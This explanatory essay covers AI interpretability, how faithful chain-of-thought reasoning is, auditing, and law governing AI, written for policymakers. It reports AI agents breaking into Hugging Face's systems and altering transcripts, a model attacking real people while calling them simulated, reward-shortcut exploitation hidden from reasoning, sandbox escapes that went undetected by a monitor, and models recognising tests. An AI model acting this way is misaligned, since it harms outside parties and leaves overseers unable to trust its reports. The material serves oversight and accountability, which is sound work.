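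A tidy graph can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, so it produced the right outputs without showing how the model computed them. Training it to use few features encouraged this error. In real language models, two kinds of transcoder sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, much as LIME and SHAP can for a loan decision. Interventions can reveal some of these mistakes, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of their intervention results follow automatically from how they set up the test, and they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

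Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that outside researchers, including some at EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, have at least been able to replicate and extend the work.

### Asking a model for its reasons

Suppose a housing official asks a language model why it recommended refusing a tenant, and the model cites late payments. How useful that answer is depends on what the official needs to know. To decide whether late payments justify a refusal, the official can check the file and the law, and does not need to know what happened inside the network.

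But if the official suspects that the tenant's surname affected the advice, the model's answer is very weak evidence. A model that learned to explain itself from human writing will tend to give the reasons that people give, and few landlords write that they refused someone because of a surname. Further questions do not help, because the replies have the same weakness. A human official, by contrast, remembers the decision and can face penalties for lying about it.

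### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude gave its account of the sum after the answer, whereas a model writes a chain of thought before its answer and draws on it while producing the rest. The chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation, so its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the process that produced the answer, should be measured.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning includes what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the researchers checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek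 R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

At rates like these, a fact's absence from the chain of thought is weak evidence that it didn't influence the decision. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that an improper fact influenced a decision, and that such an influence would appear in the model's chain of thought 25% of the time. If the reviewer finds no mention of it there, the chance falls only from 50% to about 43%.

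In another experiment, Chen's team trained models on tasks where a shortcut earned rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings, fewer than 2% of their chains of thought referred to it.

Still, a chain of thought that leaves things out can be useful for detecting misbehavior. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. A monitor, usually another language model, has to notice only one suspicious passage in a long task, so it does not need a complete account of the agent's reasons.

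Long, difficult tasks are also easier to monitor, because a model that cannot do all the work internally has to write some of it down. The newest measurements suggest that this advantage is shrinking. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests that include mathematics problems done without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the difficulty of the problems, not the time the models took.

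AISI also explicitly told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

The developers report a similar trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many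 of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Chen's percentages come from early-2025 models and may not match the rates for today's models. A newer model might mention its hints more often. But when a model can do more of its work without writing it down, readers have less reason to assume that its written reasoning includes the important steps.

### What current oversight depends on

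AISI had warned in May 2026 that this might happen. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They divided the evidence about a system into four "oversight surfaces". Each surface is useful only while AI systems keep a certain property, and nobody has guaranteed that they will keep it.

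| Oversight surface | What an overseer can examine | Property it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | Traces of the model's computations | The model represents things in ways that people can interpret |
| Chain of thought | The text the model writes while working | The model does its difficult reasoning in readable text |
| External actions | What the system does | Harmful actions look harmful |
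| Communication between agents | Messages that systems exchange | The messages are in ordinary language |

Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which these surfaces could degrade. Some are already happening, such as models recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. Others depend on designs that developers may adopt, such as systems that store memories as lists of numbers instead of text. The forecasts are judgements, and "likely" means a 55–75% chance of happening before AI research is fully automated. In an informal note on the report, Taylor described the present state of oversight as "not great, not terrible". The report concludes that oversight will probably get worse unless developers act, and that newer methods are not mature enough to make up the loss.

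UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about several things that would change this picture. One is whether developers will move to latent reasoning, in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state instead of in writing. This may be the most important disagreement for legislators, because a law requiring companies to keep every chain of thought would achieve almost nothing if models stopped producing them.

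The experts also disagreed about whether watching and controlling an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm. If so, a company could run a model it did not understand and block or reverse suspicious steps. Otherwise, it would need strong evidence about the model before using it. Much of that evidence currently comes from staged situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, and the experts disagreed about how much such tests prove. They also disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest about its reasoning would stay honest outside training.

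AISI adds that developers do not routinely track many of these properties, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing. This seems the easiest problem to fix. For example, testing how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning takes a set of problems and some computing time, but no progress in interpretability.

### From full understanding to useful tools

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes even a nearly complete account as "far out of reach". The team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges each method by how well it performs on a measurable task.

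One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, including months trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately without learning whether this was useful. Then it tried them on practical tasks. Nanda said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, sparse autoencoders performed worse than much simpler tools such as linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to labelled examples much like a logistic regression. The team had predicted that probes built on interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

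A separate comparison supports the first half of Nanda's verdict. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25* summarises a test of eight techniques on a model with a planted hidden goal. Searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the change, arguing that scientists rarely know in advance what a major discovery will be good for, so a team that expects a measurable benefit from every project will miss the most important discoveries. This may well be right in the long run, but a judge who has to decide a case this year has more use for a modest tool with a known error rate.

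Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring activations for misbehaviour that the model does not put into words. Lindsey says this is partly because written reasoning may become less informative, and partly because of a growing need to investigate incidents forensically and explain their causes to the public.

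Some newer tools produce output that a non-specialist could read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to put a list of activations into words and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. A court should also want independent checks, because a fluent paragraph about a model's "thoughts" will impress a jury more than a large, complicated graph.

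The tools are also changing quickly. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens is a recent technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like a colleague's remarks at a laboratory meeting, so an expert witness who relied on one would have difficulty defending it in court.

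### What a court or regulator could use now

Interpretability is better at showing that something influenced a model than at showing that nothing did. If an expert suppresses the features for an applicant's nationality and a refusal becomes an approval, the court has learned something important, though it should ask what else the intervention disturbed and how many other prompts the expert tried. It learns little if the expert finds no such features. Lindsey and colleagues say similarly that a safety audit that found no problem would justify only slightly more confidence in the model, because there would be a significant chance that it had missed one. A graph that shows no sign of nationality is therefore weak evidence in a company's defence, particularly if the company chose the prompt.

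For a single disputed decision, the design of Chen's experiment may be more useful than any reading of the internals, and it doesn't require access to the weights. An expert could run the applicant's file fifty times with the real address and fifty times with an address in another district, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the model rejected the application forty times with the first address and twenty with the second, the address affected its decisions, whatever reasons it wrote down. The chain of thought then serves as an ordinary document in the case. A passage that mentions the district would help the applicant a great deal, but the absence of one would do little for the company.

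A regulator, who deals with many cases, could make more use of linear probes. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have begun to use them in some products. An inspector can test a probe on labelled examples and record how often it misses what it is supposed to detect, although the probe does not explain a decision. The inspector would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

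These methods require a model that somebody can still run. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI told them was unavailable even to its own researchers. They therefore could not trace its internals or rerun it under changed conditions. They relied mainly on what the agents had written, and the agents had altered some of the transcripts.

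## Audits and the access they depend on

An audit can show how often a system fails without showing why. To audit SafeRent's tenant score, for example, an auditor could run the files of 2,000 past tenants through the software and count how many reliable payers it would have turned away. The auditor would need the software, the files and an agreed definition of a mistake, but would not have to interpret the model's weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well a system meets specific requirements. Much of the appeal of audits is that legislators can write such requirements into a statute.

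### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a public agency wants a language model to assess benefit claims. An auditor gives the model 10,000 sample claims and finds no serious errors. The model may still make some, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare failure. If every claim has the same probability p of going wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

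(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an auditor runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million decisions. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't rule out one that high. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise it to about 470 in a million.

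The bound is looser for small groups. If only 200 of the sampled claims came from people with a particular disability, the bound for them is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifty times the bound for claimants in general.

The calculation also goes wrong if the tests are less varied than they look. An auditor who produced 10,000 claims by rewording 100 originals may have learned little more than 100 tests would show, for which the bound is 3%. The bound applies to real claims only if the samples resemble them. Tests on last year's claims would miss an error that begins when the agency redesigns its form. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire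 automatically when those conditions change.

An overseer also needs to know which runs a percentage covers. In another test that AISI published in December 2026, models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused the task. If it made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither escape rate describes the product that customers use.

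### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Answers to chosen inputs | How often the system fails on those inputs |
| Internals (white-box) | Weights and activations, with the ability to retrain the model | Failures that ordinary queries miss, and abilities that the developer has suppressed |
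| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Unlawful or unrepresentative material, and test questions the model had already seen |
| Company records | Code, internal test results, logs of use | What the developer knew, how it responded and how people use the system |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that auditors should never have less than black-box access, which lets them query a system and see its outputs. Those outputs come from the system itself, so they are sure to reflect how it behaves, while a company's description of its product may not. The same queries also work on both a simple scoring formula and a large language model, so a regulator can repeat them after a company changes its software. Some companies would prefer that auditors get no further access. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its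 AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

Casper's team thinks queries alone leave too much hidden. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will handle the next input. The 3/n bound holds only if future cases come from the same source as the tests. It does not protect against a backdoor, such as a hidden rule to approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase, because a random sample will almost never contain the phrase. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

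An auditor who has a model's weights can use a program to search for failures. The program calculates which small change to the input would push the model fastest towards a bad answer, makes the change and repeats. On language models, this search often produces gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as strings that researchers had found using a model with public weights. An auditor who can also retrain the model can check whether the developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it, by testing whether training on a few harmful examples brings it back.

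Casper and colleagues argue that a model's internals can also provide evidence that it lacks a fault. They give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could detect from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. That would be better evidence than any number of sample conversations. But an auditor can only try some classifiers, and their failure does not prove that every classifier would fail. I would also not expect many audits to produce this result, because a capable language model will almost certainly encode something as basic as a user's stated politics.

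Auditors who can inspect the training data can find problems that they would miss by testing the model. Outside researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that the people using the data had overlooked. An auditor with the data can also check whether it contains the questions in a test. If it does, a high score on that test may show only that the model has seen the answers.

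Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why company records matter to auditors. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out, and the company found no further case of similar severity. An outsider with only black-box access could not have discovered any of these incidents.

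Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues from incidents of this kind that outside evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), also from Apollo, lists four things a developer should be able to show: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that people would detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred. Queries to the finished model bear mainly on the test results. An auditor needs records to check what training rewarded or what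 happened during internal use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but Anthropic's fourth incident supports it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit has established. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information and examine the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level 3 nor level 4 was feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

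### Models that recognise a test

A tenant-scoring system processes an auditor's test file exactly as it would a real application, but a language model may detect that it is probably being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it makes it less safe to assume that a model will behave in real use as it did in the audit.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

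Anthropic's own figure for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 is 43%, on a narrower measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an overseer doesn't know how far to discount the audit.

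Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, recounts that researchers did this to an earlier Anthropic model, which then cooperated with misuse and deceived people slightly but consistently more often. Reading the chain of thought would not be enough to identify the affected tests, since Anthropic has reported that its Mythos 5 model does not always say when it is aware of being tested.

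Suppose, pessimistically, that the model assessing benefit claims identifies 96% of the auditor's samples as possible tests and behaves perfectly on all of them. Then only the other 400 of the 10,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The upper bound becomes 3/400, or 7,500 failures in a million, which is 25 times the original figure. AISI's 96% doesn't justify this assumption, because a model can identify a possible test and still act as it otherwise would. But an auditor can't rule it out without measuring how much detecting a test changes the model's behaviour.

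Models also mistake real situations for simulations. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. That seems right to me, because a model that misbehaves when it believes a situation is simulated may later believe the same of a real one. Good behaviour is much less informative when the model suspects a test.

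A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some could do this when told to, but found no evidence of models trying it spontaneously.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic and check whether models can still tell they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The team also tested whether the models could distinguish such scenarios from real deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment. Evidence from real use doesn't depend on a staged scenario, but the model may already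 have done some harm by the time evaluators see it.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Hiring software raises few of these difficulties, so compulsory audits of it should be easier. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. The city can impose civil penalties for violations.

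The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 male applicants to the next stage and 38 of 100 female applicants, the ratio for women is 38% divided by 50%, or 0.76. The auditor makes the same comparison for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.76 and keep using the tool.

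Calculating an impact ratio doesn't require inspecting the model or checking whether it picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would, on average, score a perfect 1. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law also lets the auditor decide what access and evidence the audit needs. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits done under the law and raised concerns about the reliability of the data and which demographic groups the tests include. They work for a firm that sells audit software, so they know the practical problems well but also stand to gain from stricter rules.

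The larger problem was that few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most tools are fair by this measure, or perhaps employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

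New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller examined its work between July 2023 and June 2025 and reported that December. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had particular difficulty with employers that disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. It could not rely on complaints to identify them, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no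 reason to complain.

Enforcement may now improve. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed it for employers. In November, WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect generally more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. Employers still decide whether the law applies to them. A public register of every hiring tool, including those that employers consider exempt, would give inspectors a list to start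 from.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer or its software supplier normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even when auditors are honest, the published result can be misleading if the company decides which report to publish. If a faulty tool has a 30% chance of passing any one audit, a company that quietly commissions three independent audits has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass.

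Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and the companies they audit. They also want auditors to be paid in other ways and overseen by a body modelled on the one that supervises US accounting firms. A public tester such as AISI does not depend on fees from developers, and some governments now have powers to evaluate models themselves. Weapons testing had a similar conflict of interest, and the US Congress set up an independent office to reduce it.

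Control over publication may matter as much as money. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Disclosing these terms is good practice, but a veto weakens even the reviews a company allows, because readers cannot know whether it blocked others. Following an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

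### Checking a confidential model

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, since anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors work without releasing the weights to them. A company can provide an interface through which auditors run white-box tests on its servers and receive only the results. Or it can give them a mock model for developing tests, then run those tests on the real one. These interfaces need careful design, because some results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights.

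Auditors can also work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear facilities on site. Contracts and professional rules can forbid auditors to pass on what they learn, as they do in financial auditing. Casper's team points out that a company's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks, since AI developers regularly try to hire one another's employees.

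Examining a model in a secure room does not show an auditor whether the company later uses the same model. For a small tenant-scoring model, the company could deposit a copy with a third party, who would rerun any disputed decision. If the model is too valuable to deposit, the company could use cryptography instead. During the audit, the company calculates a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if any weight did, and the auditor confirms it. When the model later decides a case, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a model with this fingerprint turned this input into this output. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the weights.

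Because a language model's answers vary, the company would also have to commit in advance to the random numbers used to generate them. Otherwise it could rerun a case until it got the answer it wanted. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, which makes it hard to use with the largest models. A valid proof shows only which model ran, so the model may still be biased, and the company may have given it the wrong facts.

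### Whether validation can replace explanation

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want regulators to put more weight on validation. They classify systems by whether their outputs are reliable and whether anyone can explain them. If a system is explainable but not fully validated, they would allow it only in experiments and supervised trials. They would allow practical use of a reliable but opaque system, subject to independent validation before and after release and to liability rules. They also want public funding for shared test data. They would still have regulators ask for explanations where the burden is reasonable, but their reasoning could also support not asking for them at all.

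I think the stronger position is nearly right for a legislator deciding whether to permit tenant scores. An error rate for voucher holders would be more useful than any number of SHAP charts, and inspectors could check it again next year. But somebody has to choose what to validate, and New York chose a measure that random selection would pass. Past data can also omit the most important mistakes. A landlord has payment records only for people who got an apartment, so an auditor cannot count the rejected applicants who would have paid. To find out, landlords would have to accept some applicants with low scores and see whether they paid.

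The position is weaker for language models that can recognise a test. The most direct evidence about whether these models' good test results would carry over to real use came from researchers who found the internal activity associated with test awareness and suppressed it. They needed white-box access and some understanding of what that activity represented. An overseer who gives up on interpretability for these models will therefore also find it harder to judge how far to trust a validation result.

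## How legislatures regulate systems they cannot examine

No inspector could enforce a law requiring AI models to reason properly, because interpretability tools trace only a fraction of what a large model does, and a model's written reasoning can omit what determined its answer. Legislators therefore regulate related things that officials can check, such as the computing power used to train the model, the documents its developer publishes, how customers use it, or the harm it causes.

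Even these rules are hard to draft. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she and the legislature had already agreed on changes.

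| Law | What an official can check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whether a developer published a safety framework, followed it and reported incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus rules that a new state office may write | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Documentation, risk assessments and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
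| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Records, logs and human oversight | Delayed until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act: bans | Whether anyone sells or uses AI for a forbidden purpose | In force since February 2025, with later additions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, records and human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |
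| EU Product Liability Directive | Whether a defective product caused an injury | Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 |

### Counting the operations in a training run

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning one large enough to affect the whole European market.

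An operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a language model, developers usually estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes roughly four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the European threshold but well under the American one.

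A regulator who distrusts the developer's figures can estimate the amount of computation from the hardware. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. In 90 days it performs about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Invoices and electricity bills can confirm most of these numbers. If the result differs widely from the developer's figure, the developer may have left out later rounds of training, which SB 53 also counts.

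The main advantage of this threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. Nobody has to test the model to find out, so it doesn't matter whether the model can detect a test or deliberately fail one.

The number of training operations is a crude measure of danger, though, and it gets worse with time. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in four years with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, to get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. The count leaves out the computing a model uses after training, although a model that works on a problem for an hour can do things it could not do in a second.

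The threshold is also irrelevant to most everyday decisions. The nine-number tenant network could wrongly deny someone an apartment, but training it on 100,000 past tenants in 100 passes would take only about 540 million operations. A phone could do that in under a second.

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, accept a developer's argument that a model above it poses no such risk, and move the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department must advise every year on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

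New York's RAISE Act has moved further from measuring the model. Its original text also required training costs of more than $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Officials can verify revenue from a company's accounts, and the test spares start-ups. But a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers would also escape those duties.

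### Companies that write their own standards

Developers above the threshold mainly have to produce documents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires these large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell state agencies about critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who report concerns (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The legislature was worried about risks including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

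Brookings describes the law as a way to start with structured transparency and build evidence for later regulation. This is a sensible order for legislators who don't yet know what to require. They let each company say what it considers safe, and in a few years they can compare the companies' promises with what happened.

The weakness is that developers write their own commitments. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, and an official can check for a breach without understanding the model. But a promise to "take appropriate measures" is far harder to break than a promise not to release any model that completes a certain attack in more than 5% of attempts, so the law gives cautious developers a reason to prefer vaguer commitments.

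The difficulty with incident reports is defining an incident. SB 53's definition includes, among other things, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, but they altered some transcripts, so lawyers could argue over whether the second category applies. A developer might therefore not have to report the most instructive incident of the year, which would be an odd result. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers would be narrower in subject but much easier to apply.

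The penalties are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. New York's amendments cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so most of the pressure to comply will have to come from publicity.

### Rules for using a system

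Smaller models that screen tenants or borrowers need a different kind of rule, and the AI Act regulates them by purpose. Euronews (2025) includes analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses. A company that supplies a system for a high-risk use must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it.

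These duties do not apply yet. The "Digital Omnibus", a set of amendments that according to Cooley took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them less than a week before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for most of the listed uses as 2 December 2027. The legislators had put general words such as "appropriate" accuracy in the statute and left engineers to define them in technical standards. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished those standards.

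Human oversight will be the hardest of these duties to check. An inspector can confirm that a caseworker has the authority to overrule the software and a button for doing so. But a caseworker who must review 200 files in an eight-hour day has only 2.4 minutes for each. An inspector would learn more from records of how often caseworkers overrule the software. If the software makes mistakes in 5% of cases, 10,000 files contain about 500 mistakes, and a team that overruled it only twice missed almost all of them.

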